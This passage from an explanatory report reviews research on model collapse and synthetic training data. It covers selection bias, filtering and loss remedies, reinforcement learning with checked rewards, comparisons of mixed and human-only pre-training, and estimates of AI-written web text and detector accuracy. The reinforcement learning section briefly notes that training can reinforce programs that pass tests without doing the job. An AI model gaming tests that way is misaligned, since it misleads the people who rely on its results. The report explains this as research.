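The effect of selection depends on whether the real data keep the same share of every training set. In the accumulate regime that share shrinks towards zero, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that biased selection then destroys variety even though no one deletes anything. The paper considers cases such as a hospital or bank that checks synthetic records against its own, unrepresentative ones. In the bell-curve example, if each round keeps only the half of the samples nearest the centre, and the samples are large, about 14% of the variance is left after 10 rounds and 2% after 100. Accumulation without selection kept about 98% indefinitely, even with only 100 samples per round. Selection that looks careful can therefore undo the protection described in the previous section.

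Much of the AI content on the web has been filtered in this way, because people post what they like. The JourneyDB dataset, for example, contains Midjourney pictures that users chose to enlarge. A model trained on such pictures picks up the tastes of the people who chose them. Some of these people may be acting in bad faith, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data is not enough to protect against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses the case where users' tastes also shift in response to what a model shows them.

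### A learned filter and a changed loss

Some proposed remedies do without tests or judges at the point of selection. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a small neural network to choose samples that pull a model's parameters back towards the truth. Write $e_t$ for the error in the parameters at round $t$. The filter should shrink the squared error by some fraction $c$ each round, while sampling adds new error of size $s$:

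$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_{t+1}\|^2 \le (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|e_t\|^2 + s$$

With constant $c$ and $s$, the error levels off at $s/c$ or less. If the filter removed a tenth of the squared error each round, the total would never settle above ten rounds' worth of sampling error. (In the paper, the pull is stronger when the error is larger.)

Han and colleagues claim in the abstract that the error will vanish even with a constant sample size, but their proof assumes that $s$ shrinks to zero, which a constant sample size does not provide. The experiments used simulated normal distributions, and the filter learned from points labelled "good" because they lay closest to the true mean. Training the filter therefore required knowing the true mean, which would make the filter largely unnecessary. The results also track the estimated parameters, apparently just the mean, while Qiao and colleagues' theorem implies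 that keeping only the points nearest a target tends to reduce variety. The method is far from a usable filter for language models because, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, it needs a high-quality reference and a known type of distribution.

Another method attracted more attention in September 2026, when Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, covered a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The preprint, by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, starts from the observation that a model assigns unusually high probability to text it wrote itself. Their "truncated cross-entropy" therefore ignores any token that the model already predicts with confidence. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, the loss is

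$$\ell(p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } p \le 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

They tested it mainly on one-billion-parameter models from the Llama and Gemma families. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and they added a new batch of human text, so the human share of the data fell from 100% to about a sixth.

The abstract and Parker's article describe the result as tolerating 2.3 times as much synthetic data, while the paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times. The team measured how long a Llama model took to fall below 75% on a test of facts from its training text. The model reached that point between the first and second regeneration with ordinary training, and at around the third with the new loss. After the last stage with Wikipedia text, its average score across three tests was 61.1% with the new loss and 59.4% without.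 The gap was about as large on human text alone, at 67.8% against 65.9%. Much of the benefit may therefore have little to do with synthetic data, although the gain on the facts test was larger after the synthetic stages.

Truncated cross-entropy, a training loss, adds no outside information. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested it by having Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions and train on its own answers for five rounds. The loss largely prevented the growth in overconfidence that ordinary training caused, but the model became no better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

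That ranking matters when a model selects data by its own confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that such selection can prevent collapse in the setting they analyse. But in Sumit and colleagues' ordinary loop, accuracy on the most confident fifth of test questions fell from 87% to 80%, while overall accuracy hardly moved. A confidence filter relies on those high-confidence answers. When the team trained on only the more confident half, overconfidence got worse, though they ran that test just once. This result is consistent with the eigenvalue model's failure to pick its own best candidate and with the code models whose self-review stopped working.

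### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

A model that learns by reinforcement also trains on its own output, so it can look like the loop in the collapse papers. The mathematics is different. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average update is zero, as Sumit and colleagues point out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = 0$$

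A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so training it on exact samples of its own text doesn't push it in any direction on average. The damage comes from chance and from distortions in how the text is sampled and used. In one experiment, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, fell by 60% over four rounds when sampling excluded unlikely tokens and the model trained on each answer twice. Entropy stayed flat with exact sampling and a single pass, though this too was only one run.

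Reinforcement learning weights each sample by a reward $r(x)$, and the average update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. If the reward comes from a test, each update uses new information about which attempts worked, and the test doesn't deteriorate along with the model. The aim also differs. As Yi and colleagues note, reinforcement learning defines a good model by its reward, whereas the collapse papers test whether a model still matches the original data. Fine-tuning on successful attempts, as Microsoft did with MAI-Thinking-1, is closer to the collapse loop because the model imitates text, but it also depends on an outside check.

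Some of the risks of curating synthetic data also apply to reinforcement learning. Ferbach and colleagues show that, when each preferred sample is chosen from many options, $t$ rounds of training on preferred samples are equivalent to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of $1/t$ for departing from the original model. A weak penalty therefore allows the same narrowing as many rounds of curation. An exact test does not favour one right answer over another, but one solution method can still come to dominate by chance because the reward does nothing to preserve other methods.

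A model trained with checked rewards also learns only what the check covers. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. If a program can pass the tests without doing the job, training makes that shortcut more common. And a model can improve at mathematics while its prose becomes more uniform, because a test of the final answer doesn't measure the prose. That last effect is a reason to keep varied human text in the training data even when the checks are exact, though the experiments here don't show how large it is in a frontier model.

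## How models trained on mixed data compare with human-only models

A lab choosing a corpus cares less about whether the tenth generation of models would decay than about whether synthetic text would make its next model better or worse. Keeping the human data (the accumulate regime) limits the damage over many generations, but a mixture that never causes collapse can still produce a slightly worse model than human text alone, or a better one. Theoretical and experimental results conflict on this question, and some experimental results also conflict with each other.

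### The case against even one example in 1,000

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, make the strongest theoretical case for exclusion. Their abstract says that a synthetic share of 1 in 1,000 can be enough for collapse, by which they mean that ever larger training sets stop improving the model. (The 2024 preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* put the figure at 1%.)

They prove the result for linear regression. Human examples follow the rule $y = x \cdot w_1 + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and synthetic examples follow a somewhat different rule, $w_2$. The quality of the synthetic data is the average squared gap between the labels that the two rules give to the same input:

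$$c^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(x \cdot w_2 - x \cdot w_1)^2\big]$$

Lower is better, and $c^2 = 0$ means that the synthetic labels follow the true rule. (The paper's formal definition divides this by the number of features, but its main error formula uses the undivided version.) Let $p_2$ be the synthetic share of $n$ training examples with $d$ features each. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the error on human test data is

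$$E_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2\, c^2$$

More data shrinks the ordinary error on the left. The extra term on the right does not contain $n$ at all, so it sets a floor. With unlimited data, the regression settles on the average of the two rules, weighted by their shares, which is $w_1 + p_2(w_2 - w_1)$. This misses the true rule by a fraction $p_2$ of the gap, and squaring the miss gives $p_2^2c^2$. Collecting more data from the same mixture only brings the model closer to the wrong average. (With less data the extra term is larger, at $\big(p_2^2 + p_1p_2\frac{d}{n-d}\big)c^2$, where $p_1$ is the human share.)

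The formula also shows how much data it takes before the floor matters. The table uses $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c^2 = 1$, a value that Dohmatob and colleagues label very low quality.

| Synthetic share | Error floor | Examples per feature before the floor equals the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

The claim about 1 in 1,000 is therefore true in the limit, but the floor is a million times lower than it would be with fully synthetic data. Until the training set has about a million examples per feature, more data helps almost as much as it would without the synthetic data. Language models have no clear equivalent to the number of features, so it is hard to say whether any real training run reaches that point.

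The formula also compares a mixture with a human-only set of the same total size. A lab that has used up its human text has a different choice, between training on that text alone and adding synthetic examples to it. If the human-only model has error $E_{\text{human}}$, the larger training set lowers the ordinary error by $p_2 E_{\text{human}}$ and the mismatch adds $p_2^2c^2$. As long as $c^2$ is well below $\sigma^2$, adding synthetic data therefore helps when roughly

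$$p_2 < \frac{E_{\text{human}}}{c^2}$$

With $c^2 = 0.1$ and a human-only error of 0.01, a synthetic share of up to about 10% improves the model. With ten times as much human data, the limit drops to about 1%. This agrees with Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuning result that synthetic replies helped when there were few original examples and did harm when there were many. So even the theory that supports excluding synthetic data does so only when human data is plentiful.

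### Model size, and what the theorem assumes

Dohmatob and colleagues studied model size by limiting the regression to $m$ random combinations of the features, where $m$ stands for the size of a network. The effect of size changes when $m$ equals $n$, the number of training examples, because the model then has just enough parameters to fit every example exactly. Below that size, larger models are harmed more by poor synthetic data, while beyond it extra size can reduce the damage but doesn't remove it. In a simulation with 500 examples, 50 of them synthetic, the largest models did best when the synthetic data was good, and medium-sized ones did best when it was bad.

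The researchers also tested language models. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had it write its own versions from the same prompts. Another model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote BabiStories, so the "real" data is synthetic too. They then trained new models on mixtures with synthetic shares from 0.1% to 100%. With moderate shares, loss fell more slowly as the training set grew. The researchers report no plateau, though they expect one eventually, or at least a much worse scaling law, so the experiment doesn't confirm the 1-in-1,000 claim for language models. In a separate test using only synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above 30 billion.

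The assumption I would question first, if this were a lab's decision, is about the human data.

The theorem assumes that human examples are perfect, because it defines synthetic data as anything whose distribution differs from the test distribution, and the test data is human. But people mostly use language models to answer questions and carry out tasks, and most web pages don't resemble either. If the test is how well a model does those things, ordinary web text also has a nonzero $c^2$, and a rewritten page could have a lower one. The theorem also assumes that human and synthetic examples have the same spread of inputs, so it can't account for the benefit of synthetic text that covers a neglected topic. And its learner already extracts everything a linear model can get from the human data, whereas a language model may learn more from a fact when it is stated in several ways.

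Dohmatob and colleagues also found that giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't generally remove the error floor. Repeatedly replacing the synthetic labels with the latest model's predictions restores normal scaling if there is enough human data, but in their simulations this always did worse than training on the human portion alone.

### Text that a model writes from scratch

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this theory in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* They pre-trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, mixing human text from Dolma, an open corpus, with Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral-8x7B wrote from prompts. They measured perplexity on 22 kinds of text, including books, court opinions and medical papers.

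Average perplexity was about 21 with human text only and 49 with synthetic text only. Three mixtures averaged about 22, 24 and 27, in order of increasing synthetic share. Most of the increase therefore came from removing the last of the human text, and the mixture with the least synthetic text raised perplexity by only about 4%. On scientific papers, that mixture did slightly better than human text alone. The worst result was for the proceedings of the European Parliament, where perplexity rose from 31 to 130. Scores on seven ordinary benchmarks generally fell too.

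Cosmopedia also looked narrower than human text. Measured with Llama-3-8B, human documents had perplexities from 1 to over 100, while nearly all the synthetic ones were below 14. Choosing the synthetic documents that most resembled human text didn't help. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, for this kind of data, it is best to use only human text.

All the models had equal training budgets. The human-only model had enough text to avoid repetition, but the all-synthetic model probably had to repeat text because Cosmopedia contains only about 25 billion tokens. The test also favoured Dolma, because a model trained on many kinds of human text is better at predicting them. This makes it a fair test of a general-purpose language model, but not of how well the model answers questions.

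Their proposed remedy is to edit human text instead of generating new text. A language model reads each document and gives every token a probability. Tokens below a threshold stay as they are, and the model redraws the rest:

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) < 0.99 \\ \text{a new draw from the model} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rare and surprising words therefore survive. For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues prove that the error never exceeds twice the first model's error, however many rounds of editing follow. This bound can hold only if the editing is limited, because editing every label in every round would amount to the replace regime.

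The practical benefit is doubtful. If the model gives a token a probability of at least 99%, a new draw returns the same token at least 99 times in 100, so the edited text is almost identical to the original. In one biomedical corpus, only 27% of tokens had a probability above 90%, and fewer still would reach 99%, so editing would change fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000. Continued training on the edited corpus raised a one-billion-parameter model's average biomedical score to 40.9, compared with 38.8 for the unedited corpus. But another table in the paper, apparently for the same model and threshold, gives 38.7 for the edited corpus. The gains for Llama-3-8B were under one point.

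In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a much larger study at Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) also tested synthetic text written from scratch. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B to write "textbooks" from keywords found in web pages. Models trained only on the textbooks did notably worse than models trained only on web text, and so did models trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks did worse at first but overtook the web-only models after about 20 billion tokens.

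Kang and colleagues describe the textbook results as largely consistent with the predictions of the collapse papers. The overtaking is hard to square with that. In the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*, a mixture is worse than the same amount of human data at every size, and the gap matters more as the ordinary error shrinks. The one-third mixture did the reverse, being worse with little data and better with a lot. (Its advantage did seem to shrink in larger models.)

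### Web pages that a model rewrites

Rephrased text did better in the same study, which used Mistral-7B to rewrite web pages as either clear encyclopaedic prose or questions and answers. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on the originals, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Loss was measured on human-written text, so the gain did not come only from the model learning the format of test questions.

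Kang and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to their runs:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. If synthetic data imposed the kind of floor that Dohmatob and colleagues describe, mixtures should have a higher $E$ than web text. The fitted $E$ was lower for every mixture, and lowest for the mixture with one-third encyclopaedic rewrites. The fits predicted the loss of the largest runs to within half a per cent, but $E$ is extrapolated from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so it is weaker evidence than the runs themselves.

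Among another 400 or so models, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%, though this figure is approximate because the shares tested jumped from 20% to 50%. It is less clear why mixtures outperform either source alone. Each source lacks some words that appear often in the tests, which is a reason to combine them. But unaltered web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to the tests, and it still performed worse than the mixtures.

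The comparison's main weakness is its human-only baseline of unfiltered web text, which no serious lab trains on. Kang and colleagues themselves liken rewriting a page in good English to aggressive filtering, and filtering the web text might have achieved part of the same gain without any synthetic text.

The headline result of *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, has the same problem. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its 8-billion-parameter models averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks after training on 180 billion tokens, compared with 56.6% for models trained on RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus. Synthetic text made up 40% of the tokens in the synthetic comparison sets. The company says models trained on its data reached RedPajama's score 7.7 times faster. But BeyondWeb starts from a carefully selected subset of a better corpus, so the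 gain over RedPajama reflects selection as well as rephrasing.

The report's smaller tests are fairer. Each test uses a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, and the human text has been through the company's quality filter.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of human text, seen twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of human text | 46.2% |
| 10 billion human, plus a model's continuations | 46.2% |
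| 10 billion human, plus simple summaries | 46.7% |
| 10 billion human, plus rephrased versions of the same text | 49.2% |
| 10 billion human, plus BeyondWeb's synthetic text | 50.4% |

The last two mixtures beat a baseline that had twice as much human text and similar filtering. This is much better evidence than the headline figure, though it still comes from the seller. The comparison doesn't control for knowledge. The DatologyAI team points out that the model writing the continuations had seen far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added facts it learned from them. That applies to the rephrased text too, even if a rewriting model has less room to add facts.

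Larger generators mostly don't help more than smaller ones, although they should if added knowledge were the main benefit. In the DatologyAI tests, gains were small beyond 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that text from Llama-3-70B was no better than text from the 8-billion-parameter version, and for encyclopaedic rewrites it was worse. These results suggest that the form of the text matters a good deal, but they don't rule out knowledge transfer, since even a small generator was trained on far more text than the models trained on its output in these studies.

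### A stronger human-only baseline

In April 2026, Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face compared rephrasing methods against DCLM, an open corpus of heavily filtered web text. DCLM was the best of the four human corpora they tried. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM alone gave an average score of 13.8.

Against this baseline, most existing methods failed. Of eight rephrasing prompts from earlier work, only one clearly beat DCLM, a prompt that turns pages into varied questions and answers (14.6). Rewriting in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1. The four formats that the team designed did better, especially in a half-and-half mixture with human text:

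| Format | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half human |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| FAQs | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The human half came from a different corpus, the most educational part of FineWeb, which scored only 11.8 by itself. The mixtures therefore beat their own human data by a wide margin and the best human corpus by a smaller one. One run came closer to testing whether synthetic text helps a lab that already has good data. It mixed DCLM with tutorials generated from DCLM and scored 13.7, no better than DCLM alone. Mixing the same tutorials with the FineWeb text gave 14.8. Part of the gain may therefore come from combining two corpora, which a lab could do without any synthetic text. The team ran this check only with tutorials, the weakest of the four formats.

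The averages also hide losses on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, where synthetic formats consistently did worse than DCLM. The synthetic formats did far better than DCLM at reading comprehension. Tables raised the score on SQuAD, one such test, by almost 19 points, which adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. SQuAD consists of questions about passages, and the table prompt produces a table followed by a question about it. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that data can look better because it resembles the benchmarks, which is not the same as being better for pre-training in general.

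Variety in the generated text mattered more than its correctness. When asked for maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B always followed the required format, while only 68% of SmolLM2-1.7B's outputs had complete solutions. Yet models learned more from SmolLM2's text, so a lab that checked only whether the outputs met its instructions would have picked the worse generator. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from a Qwen3 model began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings.

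### Synthetic text without an outside teacher

In the four pre-training comparisons above, the generators had been trained on text that the human-only models had not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Apple and Stanford, removed most of that advantage in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. They asked whether a model could learn more from a fixed set of documents by generating text from them.

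The researchers first find pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as two articles about the same event. They then train a model, already pre-trained on that corpus, to write the second document when given the first. Finally, they feed it documents from the corpus and add what it writes to the training set. Given a page reviewing San Diego coffeehouses, for example, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and a promotional piece comparing the city with New York. The only outside model they used was a small embedding model from the Qwen3 family, used only to find the pairs.

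One study compared three models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on the same number of tokens. The baseline repeated its human text 20 times. The synthetic version replaced some of that repetition with newly generated documents. The third model, called the oracle, had much more human text.

| Average accuracy on question answering | 200 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
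|---|---|---|
| Repeated human text | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Human and synthetic text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| More human text | 53.2% | 57.1% |

Synthetic text delivered 42% of the oracle's gain in the smaller run and 48% in the larger one. The oracle had 20 times as much unique human text in the smaller run but only about ten times as much in the larger one, because the team ran out of documents. The larger run's result looks weaker when measured by how well the model predicts human text. Perplexity on one web collection fell by 0.02 with synthetic text and by 0.12 with more human text, so synthetic text captured about a sixth of the gain.

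The generated documents helped even though an automated check found factual errors in 15% of them in the smaller run and 9% in the larger, compared with 2% of real documents. Ordinary training doesn't extract all the information in a corpus, and generated text can make some of it easier to learn. Generated text can therefore be useful even if the simple argument is correct that a model's output can't contain information its training data lacked.

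The ranking matters most for a lab deciding what to exclude. New human text did best by a wide margin, followed by synthetic text and then the twentieth repetition of the same pages.

### Why the results conflict

Results for Cosmopedia vary across three of these studies. Training on it more than doubled perplexity in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. In the Hugging Face tests, models trained on it scored 10.3, compared with 13.8 for DCLM. But in the DatologyAI comparison, at 8 billion parameters, a model trained on a mixture with 40% Cosmopedia scored 2 points higher than one trained on RedPajama alone.

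These results are compatible. Cosmopedia made up all the training data in the two bad results and less than half in the good one. The good result also came from a comparison with lightly curated text, and it measured accuracy on exam-style questions. Explanatory prose helps a model answer such questions much more than it helps it predict parliamentary debates. The same data could easily do worse than the baseline if the baseline were DCLM, or if the test used samples of human writing instead of questions.

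The choice of test probably also explains much of the disagreement about the best synthetic share. Kang and colleagues measured loss on human text and put the best share near 30%. Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark scores and found gains at every share from 10% to 90%, with the best results between 60% and 80%.

| Study | Human-only baseline | Unique human text in the baseline | Did the generator know more? |
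|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Dolma, with ordinary filtering | Enough to avoid repetition | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered web text | Enough to avoid repetition | Yes |
| *BeyondWeb*, main result | RedPajama, lightly curated | More than in the mixture | Yes |
| *BeyondWeb*, smaller tests | Filtered RedPajama | The same as in the mixture, or twice as much | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | DCLM, filtered | The same as in the mixture, or 10 to 20 times as much | Hardly |
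| Niklaus and colleagues | DCLM, filtered | More than in the mixture | Yes |

Every study trained the models it compared on equal numbers of tokens, but none counted the computing power used to generate the synthetic text as part of the mixed models' training. No study met every condition. The cleanest test on knowledge, by Yang and colleagues, applies to a lab with so little text that it would otherwise repeat all of it 20 times. The tests with strong filtering and plenty of human text used generators that had more knowledge than the baseline model.

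If a generator's extra knowledge makes the next model better, a lab may not care where the gain came from. But that gain would disappear for a lab whose own model is already the strongest available, because it would have no stronger model to generate its data.

### The untested scale

Nobody has published this comparison at frontier scale. The largest models in these studies had 8 billion parameters and trained on 180 billion tokens. The longest runs used 1 trillion tokens, with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. By comparison, MAI-Thinking-1 was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens. Kang and colleagues say their trends need checking above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Comparing existing models can't settle the question, because MAI-Thinking-1 differs from its rivals in much more than its data, and no lab has released two large models that match except that one was trained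 with synthetic text and the other without.

The small studies show conflicting trends, so it's unclear how mixed and human-only training would compare at larger scale. DatologyAI's lead over RedPajama held at about 7 points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that models tolerated less synthetic text as they grew larger, but more as their data budgets increased. In the Apple and Stanford experiment, the gain from synthetic text fell from 2.3 points to 0.8 as the training run grew, but the gain from extra human text shrank even more, from 5.5 points to 1.7.

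## How much AI text is on the web and whether it can be removed

A lab that generates no synthetic training data still collects some from the web, where language models now write a sizeable part of the text. About 24% of the pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, by the best current estimate. Good filters can remove most but not all of this text, and they also discard some human writing.

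### Estimates of AI text online

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. It sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. It used Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted pages scoring at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of all pages showed such signs, compared with 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

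The 35% figure is the less reliable of the two. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also estimated about 35%, using the earliest saved copies of English-language sites in the Internet Archive and a commercial Pangram detector. But their figure covers sites that were new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers everything since late 2022, so the match is partly a coincidence.

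The 24% estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They took 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They sampled domains within six bands of prominence, then pages within each domain, and weighted the results to represent all pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Unlike Pew, they also corrected for the detectors' mistakes. If a detector flags a share $q$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the human ones, the true share of AI pages is

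$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text in benchmark tests. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost none could have been AI-written. At those rates, a raw count of 27% would mean a true share of about 33%. (The team's statistical model is a more elaborate version of this, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.)

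| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most prominent sites | 11.6% |
| Least prominent sites | 27.5% |

A corpus that leans towards universities, governments and well-known institutions will therefore contain much less AI text than the crawl it came from.

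The estimate for English-only pages is more than three times Pew's 10%, even though both teams used Open Pangram on the same archive, a month apart. Correcting for missed pages explains little of the gap. Pew's 10% becomes about 13% with the same 72% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, roughly what Pew saw in its older snapshots. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the text each team gave the detector. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages with too little of it, while Pew used the whole text of the page. The teams also set different cut-offs.

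Visokay and colleagues' range for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow. Their second detector, Binoculars, flagged AI pages on the real web hardly more often than human ones, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. They also had no labelled AI pages from the crawls themselves, so they had to rely on assumptions to distinguish a change in the amount of AI text from a change in how well the detector catches newer models' text.

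AI's share of new articles is higher than its share of all pages. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, studied 65,000 web addresses and found that AI wrote about half of new articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). In an update with 55,000 addresses and three detectors, Graphite found that the share had stayed at about the same level since January 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happned* (2026). AI's share of all pages can still rise while its share of new articles stays constant, because older human pages make up much of the web and AI text is more common among the additions. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

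### Whether it has harmed models so far

In 2024, the FineWeb team at Hugging Face compared web crawls by training 192 models, two per crawl. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens. Some crawls produced much better models than others, and the newest were among the good ones. The team wondered whether AI text was the reason. They had no reliable detector, so they counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". The frequency of these phrases was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

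The team concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, at least in small training runs. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI text from other differences between crawls, and the team found no conclusive explanation for the differences between the older ones. It also covers a period when the web contained little AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 7% of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024, compared with almost 30% in August 2026.

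A more recent experiment offers indirect evidence. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) pre-trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of text from three web corpora. A detector showed AI text rising after November 2022 in the two corpora that extend that far. If this text were badly damaging, models trained on the latest years might do especially poorly on older human text. But on average, models lost less performance when trained on later text and tested on earlier text than the other way round. Most of the years in that average predate ChatGPT, so the result does little to rule out such damage.

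Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. They found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style. The similarity in meaning could come from the models or from the kinds of site that use them, since product guides would be repetitive whoever wrote them. Still, the findings suggest that a corpus could lose variety in subject matter before its factual quality falls.

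None of these tests compares a model trained on a recent crawl with an otherwise identical model trained on the same crawl without its AI text. Until someone runs that comparison at today's levels of contamination, the absence of visible harm is weak evidence that training on such crawls is safe.

### Detecting AI pages one at a time

Developers already filter web text for quality, but those filters look for bad writing, and AI text is usually fluent. Even nonsense can pass the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a tool that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless generated pages. One such page had reached FineWeb, where the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. A reproduction of FineWeb's filters let through 3% of the archived maze pages.

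AI detectors work in two main ways. Supervised classifiers such as Open Pangram learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars uses two language models. It measures how unpredictable the text is to one model, then divides that by how unpredictable one model's predictions are to the other. A low ratio suggests machine writing, because the text is more predictable than its subject alone would explain.

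Consider a hypothetical crawl of 1 billion pages, of which AI wrote 30%. A detector that catches 90% of the AI pages removes 270 million and leaves 30 million. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the human pages, it discards 7 million and leaves 693 million. The synthetic share of what remains is

$$\frac{30}{30 + 693} \approx 4.1\%$$

Measured error rates give a wide range of results for the same crawl.

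| Detector | AI pages caught | Human pages flagged | AI pages left | Human pages lost | Synthetic share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 1% | 30 million | 7 million | 4.1% |
| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 72% | 4.5% | 84 million | 31.5 million | 11.2% |
| Open Pangram, bilingual pages | 72% | 28.5% | 84 million | 199.5 million | 14.4% |
| Pangram 4 | 87% | 0.01% | 39 million | 70,000 | 5.3% |

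The commercial detector in the last row, from the same company, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Its 87% detection rate is derived from its overlap with Open Pangram on a benchmark of AI text largely from 2023, so the rate may be higher or lower on text from current models. Its maker charges by the word, and Visokay and colleagues could afford to run it on only a small part of their sample. A large lab can avoid that charge by training its own detector, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1.

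Adding a second detector helps less than its error rate suggests. Open Pangram and Binoculars each missed about 28% of the AI texts in that benchmark. If their misses were independent, about 8% would get past both, but the misses overlapped, and the reported correlation implies about 13%. As with any verifier, running the same detectors again would not catch the texts they had missed.

### Whose pages get thrown away

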